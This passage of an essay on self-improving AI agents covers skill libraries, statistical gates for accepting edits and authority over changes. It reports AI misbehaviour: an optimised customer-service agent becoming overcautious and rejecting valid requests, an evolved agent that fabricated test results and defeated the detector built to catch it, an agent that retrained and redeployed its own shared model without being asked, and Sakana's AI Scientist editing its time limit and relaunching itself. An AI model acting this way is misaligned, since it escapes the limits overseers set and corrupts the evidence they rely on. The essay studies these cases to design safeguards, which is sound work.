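The same study found agents that became too cautious. An optimiser that rewrote an agent's workflow to handle complex customer-service requests kept adding checks. Each check could prevent a real error, but together they made the agent reject valid but unusual requests, or give up on conversations it could have rescued. With GPT-5.1, the final workflow completed 41.8 percent of simple requests, compared with 52.8 percent for a version that the researchers had restricted to stay close to the original. Some of the underlying samples are tiny, such as the airline tests, which had 14 simple tasks, so the gap there between 57.1 and 64.3 percent is a single task.

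### Whether libraries only gain abilities

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that an agent's set of tools works like a ratchet. The argument is as follows:

1. An agent keeps adding tools to its library.
2. It keeps the tools that prove useful.
3. A dangerous tool can be useful.
4. Therefore, once a useful but dangerous tool enters the library, it stays there permanently.

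The second premise, that libraries only gain abilities, is not true of every library. The agents in the 30-skill experiment lost skills that were still useful. According to Mao and colleagues, Hermes's cleanup process marks skills as stale after 30 days and archives them after 90.

A size limit on a skill library could remove a rare but important safeguard and keep a harmful procedure. The 30-skill library deleted the skills its agent used least. Those might include the procedure for restoring a lost database, which the agent seldom needs, while a useful procedure with a harmful step might be among the most used. Neither study tests this directly, but Mao and colleagues found that harmful procedures survived three rounds of harmless updates. Removing them requires a rule based on safety as well as use.

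### A loop that settled down

Sechdeva's account supports a more optimistic view. At Salesforce, reviewers kept making the same comments on new skills, so engineers built a weekly process to turn repeated comments into edits to the skill generator. It works as follows:

1. The process starts only if contributors have merged at least 15 new skills and no earlier edit from the process is still awaiting review.
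2. A model collects the reviewers' comments, groups similar ones, and ranks them by frequency and severity.
3. An editing agent makes up to five improvements, changing at most 100 lines.
4. The edited generator goes through tests of whether its skills load for the right requests, whether their files follow 21 formal rules, and how good their content is. Any decline cancels the edit.
5. A person reviews the edit before it takes effect.

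Sechdeva argues that such a loop settles by itself. As the generator improves, its skills attract fewer comments, which lead to fewer edits, until the generator stops changing. Of the first six cycles, only two made changes, and three ended at the starting check because there was too little to act on. When the field rules changed, comments increased again, and the seventh cycle made five edits without anyone asking for them.

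This is evidence against the idea that a self-editing system must keep changing until it breaks. It comes from a working process in a company, with limits on each edit and a person at the final step. Chen and colleagues expect a loop to converge when it improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. The reviewers in this process are external to the agent, though they may not be fixed.

The loop didn't slow down steadily, though, since the two cycles that made changes were the first and the sixth. Sechdeva points out that the sixth made only minor edits and left the main instructions alone. Sechdeva also says that only the system noticed the outdated field rules, but it learned of them from reviewers' comments on five pull requests.

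### Whether fewer comments mean better skills

Sechdeva measures success by the decline in repeated comments. Roughly, the number of comments in a cycle is

C = n × d × p

where n is the number of skills under review, d the average number of faults in each, and p the chance that a reviewer comments on a given fault. C falls if the skills improve, but it also falls if contributors submit fewer skills or reviewers become less attentive.

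Suppose reviewers look at 20 skills with three faults each and comment on half the faults, leaving 30 comments. If the generator improves until the skills average 1.5 faults each, the count of comments falls to 15. If the generator stays the same but reviewers begin to trust it and comment on only a quarter of the faults, the count also falls to 15. In both cases, the loop makes fewer edits.

Sechdeva acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the loop has nothing to learn from when reviewers approve everything. It is also unclear why some cycles stopped early. The starting check counts merged skills and looks for an edit still awaiting review, so a cycle could stop because contributors were busy with something else or because nobody had reviewed the last edit.

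The loop's own tests are better evidence because they don't depend on how many comments reviewers write. But they mostly check format, loading and writing quality. A skill with a harmful step could pass all of them, and reviewers might miss it too. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the unsafe skills typically scored about 4 out of 5 for stealth. Comment counts are a reasonable guide to easily visible faults, such as a bad name or a missing field, but not to the most harmful forms of drift.

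To find out whether skills have improved or review has become less careful, a team could plant known faults in a few skills and count how many the reviewers catch. This gives an estimate of p, which the team can use to estimate d. Salesforce will need a measure like this if its plans succeed, because it eventually wants skills to go into use without human review. A bot that has learned from people's reactions to its past comments would then be the only reviewer, and those reactions would stop.

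## The evidence a change should need before it is kept

Salesforce hopes that its skills will eventually go into use without a person reading them first. An agent that works this way needs a check on the evidence that is good enough to replace human review. Researchers first required proof that a change helps, then accepted a better benchmark score, and have recently tried to limit the risk of keeping a bad change that scored well by chance.

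### From proof to benchmark scores

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the rewards it can earn. One part works on the task while another searches for proofs. The program tries to raise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

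u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the present moment and T is the end of the program's lifetime. If the searcher proves that making a particular rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone, the program makes it. Leaving the code alone includes searching for a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that making the change now is better than continuing to search.

The drawback is that the machine has to ignore real improvements if it can't prove they are improvements. An agent built on a language model would have to ignore nearly all of them, since nobody has axioms that predict how a new line in a skill file will change a model's behavior.

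Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with test scores. They point out that a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, and that the only practical way to find out is to try. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and runs for 80 rounds on a model whose weights never change:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
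2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

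The fourth step requires much less than an improvement. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their parents, and a version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse than the full system. An archived agent is only a starting point for further attempts, so keeping a weak one does little harm. Using an agent for real tasks needs more evidence.

The Polyglot results also show how a search inflates scores on the tasks it uses. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0 percent, up from 14.0, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points. It was probably smaller because the agents had adapted to those 50 tasks, and because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

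### Why repeated testing misleads

If a gate accepts a useless edit 5 percent of the time, the chance that it rejects 20 useless edits in a row is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, so the agent has a 64 percent chance of keeping at least one. With 60 useless edits, that chance rises to 95 percent. An agent that proposes an edit after every task would reach 60 useless edits within weeks.

Checking one edit several times causes a similar problem. For example, the harness might run the old and new versions on the same tasks and ignore tasks on which both succeed or both fail. If the edit is useless, it has a 50 percent chance of winning each remaining task. The harness checks after 5 such tasks and accepts the edit if it won all 5, which happens by luck 3.1 percent of the time. Otherwise it checks again after 8 tasks and accepts at least 7 wins (3.5 percent), and then after 11 tasks and accepts at least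 9 wins (3.3 percent).

A useless edit has less than a 5 percent chance of passing any single look, but a 6.3 percent chance of passing at least one. More looks raise that chance further, and a harness with no limit on looks would eventually accept any useless edit. People add looks without noticing whenever they run "a few more tests" on a change that nearly passed.

### A score that survives repeated looks

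An e-value is a running score for the evidence that a change helps, and it stays valid however often the agent checks it. The score starts at 1. In a simple form, the agent multiplies it by 1.5 for each task that only the new version gets right and by 0.5 for each task that only the old version gets right. Ties leave it unchanged. The agent keeps the change if the score reaches 20.

| Losses | Wins needed | Score with that many wins | Score with one win fewer |
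|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 24.3 | 16.2 |

The guarantee comes from the choice of multipliers. If a change is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, and the expected score stays at 1 after any number of tasks. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets half of their money on each toss of a fair coin, and stops on reaching 20 dollars. If more than 1 in 20 gamblers reached 20 dollars, the average gambler would leave with more than one dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. A useless change therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. A harmful change loses more often than it wins, so its chance is no higher.

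Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the general form. With X = 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the score after n tasks is

E_n = (1 + λX_1)(1 + λX_2) … (1 + λX_n)

where λ is the share of the money the gambler stakes, here 0.5. To limit the risk to α, the harness waits for the score to reach 1/α. Yin, Liu and Qi's rule for stopping an asset loop multiplies its evidence in much the same way, but there a high score is a reason to stop.

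Being able to check the score at any time means requiring more evidence. Five straight wins would satisfy an ordinary 5 percent test planned for exactly five deciding tasks, while this e-value needs eight. The size of the stake, λ, also matters. With λ at 0.5, the score tends to grow only if the change wins more than 63 percent of the deciding tasks. A change that wins 60 percent is a real improvement, but its score would usually shrink. With λ at 0.2, its score would tend to grow, but would take roughly 150 deciding tasks to reach 20. Wu and colleagues address this by dividing the starting amount among several values of λ and adding up the results, and the combined bet is still fair.

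The tasks must also be new. If the agent wrote an edit to fix five particular failures, success on those five is weak evidence that the edit will help with others. The harness should freeze the edit before drawing the tasks for the final test.

### One error budget for many edits

A bar of 20 limits the risk from a single edit, so an agent that proposes many still runs into the 64 percent problem. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, the limit applies to the whole series. The designer picks a total risk δ, such as 5 percent, and the kth edit to reach the final test receives the share

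α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

These shares are one half of δ, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, and they never add up to more than δ. The chance of ever accepting an edit that doesn't help can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, so it stays below 5 percent however many edits the agent proposes. Each edit faces a higher bar than the one before:

| Edit | Share of the risk | Score needed | Straight wins needed |
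|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 5th | 0.17% | 600 | 16 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 8,400 | 23 |

The required score rises steeply, but the number of wins needed to reach it doesn't, because each win multiplies the score. A team that knows it will test at most 20 edits could give each an equal share. Every edit would then need a score of 400, or 15 straight wins.

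Rejected edits also use up their shares of the budget, and a crash or restart must not set the count back to one. The shares must add up to no more than the intended budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) warns that an obvious schedule for an unlimited series of edits adds up to 1.69 times that amount.

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a problem where they could calculate the true value of every change. In each of 2,000 runs, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical routine over 40 rounds. When the program kept any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5 percent of the runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none did. The error budget also raised the share of tasks solved by the final settings from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but it required about nine times as many comparisons.

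An e-value test with a fixed 5 percent risk for each change did just as well, with slightly fewer comparisons. When the routine had to be more accurate, even the crude eight-task rule led to no mistakes, so the extra testing did not help. These results therefore support testing a change on fresh tasks more strongly than they support using a shared budget.

Their other demonstration involved training an image classifier. The first proposed change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the final test, and the system kept it. The second had looked 0.43 points better during development, but in 25,000 fresh comparisons it won 401 and lost 405, so the system rejected it. On a separate set of images, its advantage was only 0.04 points. Both decisions come from a single run. Wu and colleagues have rewritten the paper since 2025 and no longer count some earlier results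 as certified improvements because the recorded evidence doesn't support them.

### What the test tasks leave out

Passing such a gate means that a change improves the average score on a particular supply of tasks and that luck doesn't explain the gain, but those tasks may still be badly chosen. The skill that told a model to answer "A" without reasoning would have passed an e-value test, because it would have raised the score again on fresh draws from the same test set.

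An average can also hide a rare disaster. By the table of wins and losses, an edit to the release-notes skill can pass with 13 wins and 3 losses, even if one of those losses is a week in which the agent published details of a security flaw without asking an editor. The gate also needs a short list of cases in which a single failure rejects the edit, whatever its score. Wu and colleagues likewise say that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

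A gate that accepts edits for being "not clearly worse" can let small losses add up. If each edit may lose one point, ten edits can lose ten points even though every one passed. This is called bio-creep in research on updates to medical prediction models. Comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one would reveal the total loss.

### A frozen model and tests that must first fail

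*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, a July preprint from a group at JP Morgan, builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Its system, SEA, repairs software bugs using a model whose weights never change. SEA may alter only the harness and a small component that chooses among short strategy instructions, such as one to make the smallest possible edit. When SEA proposes a change to the harness, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the change only if a cautious estimate of the gain clears a threshold.

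A more widely useful idea is the rule for tests that the agent writes itself. SEA keeps the benchmark's own tests out of sight while the agent works. Instead, a model reads the bug report and writes tests for the correct behaviour:

1. The harness runs each test on the unrepaired code. A test that passes there is discarded, because it can't tell broken code from repaired code.
2. The harness also rejects tests that time out or fail because of their own syntax errors. A model then checks that the remaining failures match the symptom in the bug report.
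3. A proposed repair scores the share of admitted tests that it turns from failing to passing.
4. The benchmark's own tests run once, on the finished repair, to measure the result.

This works partly because reproducing a bug is easier than fixing it. The same rule could apply to the release-notes skill. To justify a new line about removed options, the agent would have to supply a change list for which the current skill produces bad notes and the edited skill produces good ones.

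Even with this rule, a self-written test can accept a bad repair. For example, a test that checks one date will fail on broken date-handling code but pass on a "repair" that handles only that date. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* therefore calls a repair that passes the self-written tests "promising" and reserves "resolved" for one that passes the hidden tests. If no self-written test qualifies, SEA caps the score at 0.9 so that it keeps searching when it has the least evidence.

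On 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching on SEA's algorithms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with the model GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with GPT-5.5. These results come from single runs, and Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

These gains also provide almost no evidence about the statistical gate, because the researchers had switched it off in those runs. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for all the other parts together. When they ran GPT-5.5 with the gate alone, the gate accepted no edits, yet the system solved 36 tasks. The researchers treat this as a lucky run of the setup that had scored 29. If that is right, chance alone can move the result by seven tasks, more than either reported gain.

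A rough calculation supports this doubt. Of the 52 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 17 in every configuration and 10 in none, which leaves 25 that varied. If each of those were a coin toss, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of 3.5 tasks. The gains would also fall short under the simple e-value. Even if the two GPT-5.5 runs differed only on the five extra tasks, the score would be 1.5^5, or 7.6.

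The ten tasks that GPT-5.5 never solved point to a different limit, which is that a gate can only select from the changes and solutions the agent proposes. More attempts help only if each has some chance of producing a good repair. If the agent can't produce one, a stricter gate won't help, but a better model or a person might.

### Gates for skills and harness edits

Research on skills gives a reason not to save everything an agent writes. *SkillsBench* (2026), which now covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of agent and model, reports that human-curated skills raised success rates by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points across combinations.

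That comparison leaves out skills the models wrote for themselves, which an earlier version of the benchmark included. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports that success rates with self-written skills averaged 1.3 points below those with no skills. *SkillJuror* (2026) summarises the benchmark as finding that self-written skills are sometimes ineffective or even harmful. The average difference is close to no effect, and some of the skills may have helped.

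The earlier version also reported lower scores with skills on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on a kind of task that the model already did well and for which the skill gave conflicting guidance. A skill library can raise the average score while lowering scores on particular tasks, so each skill needs its own test.

SkillOpt is one of two methods that check changes to an agent's skills before keeping them. It trains a single skill document and keeps only the edits that pass a validation test. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on harmful skills, it was the only method after which no agent caused harm in the new session, though the experiments don't show whether the validation test was the reason.

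Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, give each skill a contract, which lists when the skill applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it. The system checks the contract against recorded tasks. If a run satisfied the contract but the task failed, the contract may be too loose. If a run broke the contract but the task succeeded, it may be too strict. Either mismatch prompts a revision, which has to pass several checks on past runs:

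1. The revised contract disagrees with the actual outcomes no more often than the old one.
2. It rejects no larger a share of the successful runs.
3. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, is no lower.
4. If the revision alters a mandatory requirement, at least one of these measures must improve.

The revision must also preserve the skill's original purpose. This protects against drift.

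The gate has two gaps. First, it covers only revisions, so a newly added skill becomes available to the agent at once, before it has a contract. Second, the three measures test how well the contract predicts the outcomes of old runs, but a revision may also change the procedure, and old runs can't show what the agent would do with new instructions. Ma and colleagues report success rates for the whole system of 95.3 percent on simulated household tasks and 85.9 percent on simulated shopping, but a team that borrowed the gate would still want to rerun some tasks with the revised skill.

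For edits to a harness, it helps to have the agent predict their effect. Before the test, the agent records which failing tasks the edit should fix and which working tasks it might break, and the harness later compares this record with the results. Suppose 50 tasks currently fail, and 5 of them succeed after the edit. That could easily be noise. But if the agent had named 5 tasks in advance and 4 of those are among the 5 that now succeed, luck is a poor explanation. Picking 5 of the 50 at random would do that well about once in 9,400 attempts. (The calculation assumes that all 50 were equally likely to succeed by chance. An agent could cheat by naming tasks that often succeed anyway.)

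Such a record can also reveal a wrong diagnosis. In SEA, about half of one group of proposed code edits failed to apply. The obvious explanation was that the model had copied stray plus and minus signs from the bug report, so the harness tested a simple script to remove them on 34 recorded failures. The script fixed none, because most of the edits targeted code that an earlier repair had already replaced. Without that test, a programmer confident in the first diagnosis would probably have installed the script.

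### When the agent can reach the test

All of this assumes that the agent can't influence the measurement. Passing a test, like a critic's approval, is evidence only if good work passes more often than bad. If the agent can change the test, a useless edit can pass as often as a useful one, so the result is not evidence.

Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a side experiment. Their agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes invented the results of tools it had never used. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers asked the system to evolve an agent that didn't do this, and scored each new agent on three tasks. To catch invented results, the harness added special markers to genuine tool use and looked for imitations of those markers in the model's text.

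After 150 rounds, the second-best agent scored 1.67 out of 2 and had partly solved the problem. The best agent had a perfect score, but it had defeated the detector instead of stopping the inventions. Keeping the highest-scoring agent would have meant keeping the one that cheated. The researchers had hidden the checking code, and report that gaming was more common when they didn't. Hiding a test evidently helps, but it doesn't put every part of the measurement out of the agent's reach.

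The gains in the main experiment may still be real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, a benchmark it had never seen, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. Gaming one test is unlikely to help on another, so a test from a separate source is a good check on a suspicious score.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires this separation. The agent may change the model, the training procedure or the code under test, but not the evaluator, the access to test data, the program that computes the evidence, or the record of the risk already used. An edit to any of those needs its own justification, since the old test can't be used to justify its replacement. SEA's self-written tests are compatible with this rule because they only guide the work, and the result is measured with tests that the agent never sees.

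By this reasoning, the agent's own opinion is the weakest evidence for a change. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals used in self-improvement, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and find that systems have improved most where the signal was strongest. A formal verifier still needs the same protection from the agent's edits, because an agent that can rewrite a proof checker can make it accept anything.

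### Whether strict gates block useful learning

Experiments partly support the objection that an agent required to prove every change will hardly learn anything. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the shared error budget led to lower final performance than a fixed 5 percent risk per edit in all four settings. In one setting, it accepted 5.0 useful edits per run, compared with 5.4 under the looser rule, and needed 7,135 comparisons instead of 5,960. At least 98.7 percent of the reduction in faulty runs came from runs whose only mistakes were edits with no effect, so the budget prevented almost no harm that the looser rule would have allowed.

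The rising bar explains part of this. With at most 512 comparisons per edit, a small real improvement had a 28.7 percent chance of passing when the allowed risk of error was 5 percent. At the lower risk allowed for the tenth edit, the chance was 4.6 percent, and even the best possible test would have detected the improvement only 14.6 percent of the time. If the evidence available for each edit has a fixed limit, a lifetime error budget provably allows only a finite number of accepted edits on average. An agent under such a rule eventually stops learning unless it can gather more evidence for later edits.

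These are strong reasons against using a lifetime budget for every small change, but weaker reasons against testing on fresh tasks, which the looser rule also did. An edit with no effect on performance is harmless in a simulation, but in a skill file it adds a line that the agent must read every time and that may conflict with a later one.

A gate can also be strict about what the agent uses without limiting what it explores. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached its best agent through two ancestors that performed worse than their own parents, which it could do because it had kept them in an archive. SEA puts some rejected harness versions back in the queue if they produced a good repair. An edit that fails today can be stored and retested when there are more cases to test it on.

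The standard of evidence should also depend on what the edit can damage. A team may accept weaker evidence for a change that is easy to undo, but an edit to a test or a safety step should need the strongest evidence. Most saved lessons will never have enough data for a statistical test. The release-notes agent, for example, writes about 50 sets of notes a year. If an edit matters in one week out of five, eight straight wins would take 40 weeks of change lists.

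For an edit like that, a few well-chosen cases are better evidence than a large random sample. The instruction to name the replacement for every removed option should correct the notes for an old change list that the current skill gets wrong, without making the notes for other weeks worse. The instruction to leave out configuration changes would fail on any list that contains an important one, provided someone other than the agent picked the list.

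## Who may change what

An agent may lack the authority to make an edit even if the edit passes every test. Suppose the release-notes agent rewrites the script that fetches merged changes, and the new script returns the same changes in half the time. But the script may belong to the security team, which uses it for its own report and has to answer for any mistake in that report. Someone with authority over the script still has to agree to the change, even when the evidence shows that it works.

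### Ability, authority and what a request implies

A request also implies permission to make some changes it doesn't mention. This permission is vaguer than an agent's write scope (what it can alter) or its change authority (what someone has explicitly allowed it to alter). If an editor asks the agent to get rid of the broken-link warnings in this week's notes, the agent may correct a mistyped address, although nobody mentioned addresses. Deleting the link check would also get rid of the warnings, but few editors would mean that.

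Agents need implied permission, because listing every allowed step would often take longer than doing the work. But two people can read the same request differently, and an agent may read it in a third way. A rough test is whether the person who made the request would expect the agent to ask first. They are more likely to expect it if the change will outlast the task or affect people who had no part in the request, and deleting the link check does both.

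Least privilege, a principle of computer security since the 1970s, helps set the limits. It holds that a program should have only the access its job requires. The program starts with no access and someone must grant each permission, so anything overlooked stays off limits. Under this rule, the release-notes agent could only read the merged changes and write to one drafts folder.

Separation of duties comes from accounting and restricts authority. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not do both for the same voucher. The restriction depends on who prepared each voucher, not on the clerk's job title. Similarly, an agent could be a good reviewer of other agents' skill edits and still have no right to approve its own.

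### The agent that replaced its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security lab Irregular in September 2026, describes an agent that stayed within its technical access but made a change nobody had asked for. Irregular ran two instances of one open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download). One instance powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application the agent had to maintain. Both loaded the same saved copy of the weights.

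The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had made up. It initially scored 0 percent on a set of kelp queries held back for testing. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the model came from Alibaba's Qwen family and the prompt ended with "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." Irregular did not mention training, weights or deployment in the prompt.

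The agent could edit the application's code and run local tests. It also had training tools, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new version. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and replaced the old version with the result. From then on, the application and all later instances of the agent ran on the new model. The agent could instead have changed only the software around the model, for instance by adding kelp's rules to the application's prompt.

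The environment strongly affected whether agents proposed fine-tuning. They did so more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiment shows that a routine maintenance request can lead to a new model. It is a poor guide to how often this happens in companies, because few coding agents have access to all three of the things required: weights, training tools and a deployment path.

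The replacement had effects beyond kelp. TechRadar reports that Irregular had planted six invented values in the training data, and that the new model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. Irregular also found that the model could lose a refusal it had learned when an agent retrained it. These changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

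### Disobedience or an unstated limit

The agent did not break any instruction. Irregular had given it a result to achieve without restricting its methods, and retraining is a normal way to make a model better at a task. The last sentence of the prompt, "You have full shell access", may have encouraged a broad reading. It describes an ability, but people who give someone broad access usually mean to grant some permission to use it.

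The argument against the agent is that a request about one application did not imply permission to change a model that also served others, whose users had not asked for anything. An engineer who found that a fix required replacing a shared component would normally talk to its owner first, even without a written rule. But this custom varies between companies. In a two-person company with one model and one application, the same request might mean retraining the model, and an agent can't always tell which kind of company it is working for.

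"Unstated limit" is therefore the better description. It also fits the finding that agents proposed training less often when they had another clear fix, which suggests that they were looking for something that worked and had no particular aim of changing themselves. (It doesn't prove this, since an agent with such an aim might also respond to an easy alternative.)

The description determines the remedy. Someone has to state the limit, because even a perfectly obedient agent could have done the same. A simple limit would cover this case. Implied permission would be enough for the agent to change the current piece of work, but it would need explicit authority to change a reusable asset. The model's weights are a reusable asset, so the agent would have had to ask before changing them.

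Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be legitimate while their combination produces a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. Separation of duties helps prevent this. An agent that can train but not deploy can only leave a candidate model for others to test, and one that can deploy but not train can only install versions made by others. Either restriction would have kept the agent from replacing the model with one of its own.

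A model can also alter its own weights with permission. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fan, Liu and nine co-authors had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them. In each session, the model received its weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace without internet access or training tools. It could test an edit by running itself up to 20 times, and then had to submit or withdraw the edit.

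In eight reported sessions under one version of the procedure, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 problems it had not seen. The gains come from only one model family and only in maths, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. This model modified itself more deeply than Irregular's agent did, since it changed its own weights without training. But it had an explicit task, worked in a closed environment, and started each session from the original weights. Even so, Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that a model has made.

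### Proposing and committing

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* describes an asset loop with a single update rule, f, which turns the current agent into the next one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, another survey, likewise defines self-improvement as an operator that "obtains and commits" updates. For the purpose of control, it helps to split the rule in two:

q_j = p(Π_j, τ_j, r_j)

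Π_{j+1} = Π_j with the change q_j, if a(q_j) = 1, and otherwise Π_j

Here p is the step in which the agent uses its record of the task and the feedback to propose a change, q_j. A person or program outside the agent makes the decision a, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. Only whoever carries out the decision needs write access to the asset. An agent that can only propose changes may still make mistakes or follow instructions that an attacker hid in a document, but its proposal has no effect on later tasks until it is accepted.

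Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgent*, describe a working version of this split in an assistant for foreign-trade businesses. Its agents can read skills and propose changes to them, but have no tool for writing them. A change takes effect as follows:

1. An agent proposes a new skill, a revised one, or a replacement for an exact passage.
2. The server checks the proposal and rejects it if, for example, a file is too large or its path leads outside the skill's folder. If the proposal passes, the server stores it and sends the agent only a receipt.
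3. The user sees the proposal, including every file it would write.
4. If the user confirms, the server applies the stored copy. It refuses if the skill has changed since the agent proposed the update, and it keeps one previous version so that the user can undo the change.

Applying the stored copy prevents an agent from showing the user one text and writing another. The check for later changes prevents a similar mismatch, in which a user approves a small correction to Monday's version of a skill and loses an edit from Tuesday without having agreed to it.

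The assistant's memory seems to lack this protection. An agent that reviews finished sessions can write notes there, apparently without confirmation. Memory can be as influential as a skill, as Shao and colleagues found with their coding agent's saved strategies.

A user's confirmation also shows that a change is authorized, not that it is good. Zhang and colleagues note that another system, AutoRefine, accepts a new skill only after replaying old failures to check that the skill fixes them, while EvoAgent relies on the user's confirmation instead. In the released version, a skill's success rate starts at 100 percent and does not update automatically, so the user can judge the skill's text but has no real record of its results. An exporter may know the trade well and still miss a bad line in a procedure. Systems should require both a test result and the consent of someone entitled to give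 it.

Other systems do not have this split. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes how a second model turns each failed task into a rule and adds it to the agent's system prompt, the instructions that apply to every later task. MetaClaw also retrains the agent's model when the user seems to be away, which it infers from set sleeping hours, keyboard inactivity and the user's Google calendar. The rules alone raised one model's accuracy by up to 32 percent relative to its starting point. A person who installs MetaClaw has presumably authorised this process in general, but they have not seen any particular rule, and the retraining happens when they are least likely to notice it.

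### An authority table for the release-notes agent

A team can settle most of these questions in advance by listing the agent's assets and naming who may do what with each. This is one reasonable version for the release-notes agent:

| Asset | Who may propose a change | Who may commit it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This week's draft | Agent, critic, editor | Agent | None |
| Published notes | Agent | Editor | All changes present, links working, editor has read the text |
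| Memory note | Agent, editor | Agent if a user stated the fact, otherwise the editor | The user's own words and the date |
| Release-notes skill | Agent, anyone on the team | Editor | A past week that the current skill gets wrong and the new one gets right, with no harm to other weeks |
| Script that fetches changes | Agent, developers | The script's owner, after asking the security team | Same results on stored inputs, apart from the intended difference |
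| Project instruction file | Agent, developers | Project maintainer | Reruns of several kinds of task, not only release notes |
| Link check, other tests, critic's instructions | Agent, developers | A maintainer who did not write the change | A case in which the current check gives the wrong verdict |
| Round limit, budget, permissions | Agent, developers | The person responsible for the agent's costs and access | Records of runs that the limit cut short |
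| Model weights | Model team | Owner of the model | Tests for every service that uses the model, including tests of refusals |
| This table | Anyone on the team | Project lead and one other person | A written reason |

The agent may not change anything that isn't listed in the table. This will sometimes block useful work, and the team can then add a row.

The agent may propose changes to its own tests and limits. The link check, for example, could be faulty, and the agent is likely to be the first to run into the fault. A proposal is only text for the maintainer to read, so the main danger is that the maintainer will believe a false claim in it. Requiring each proposal to include an example of a wrong verdict makes it harder to mislead the maintainer.

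The right to commit can also belong to a program. Once the editor trusts the tests for the skill, the team could let the harness accept any edit to the skill that passes them. That would delegate the editor's authority to a fixed rule, and it remains sound only while the agent can't edit the rule or the tests.

Giving a second agent the right to commit changes is less satisfactory. It helps if the second agent has its own account, because the writer can then no longer bypass the decision. But models tend to share errors, so if both agents run the same model, the second is barely more likely than the first to spot a mistake.

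### Why limits, tests and permissions must be out of reach

The lower rows of the table depend on a simple argument:

1. A limit restrains an agent only if it stays in force whatever the agent outputs.
2. If the limit lies within the agent's write scope, the agent can change it.
3. Such a limit therefore lasts only as long as the agent leaves it alone, and offers no more protection than an instruction.

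For the same reason, the agent must not be able to change its own permissions, the table that assigns authority, or the tests used to judge its changes.

The AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in 2024, illustrates this. It proposed machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted papers about the results. When some experiments exceeded Sakana's time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that started its own script again, and each new copy did the same until a person intervened. Nobody had told the system to leave these parts of the code alone, so this was another unstated limit. A timer in a separate program that the system could not edit would have been a stronger remedy than stating the limit, because it would have ended the experiment on time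 regardless of what the system did.

Working out what an agent can really alter takes some care, because one permission can lead to another. Let W be the set of things that the agent can alter directly. Then extend W as follows:

1. If W contains the permission settings for an asset, add the asset.
2. If W contains a program or text that another process runs or follows, add everything that process can alter.
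3. Repeat until nothing new appears.

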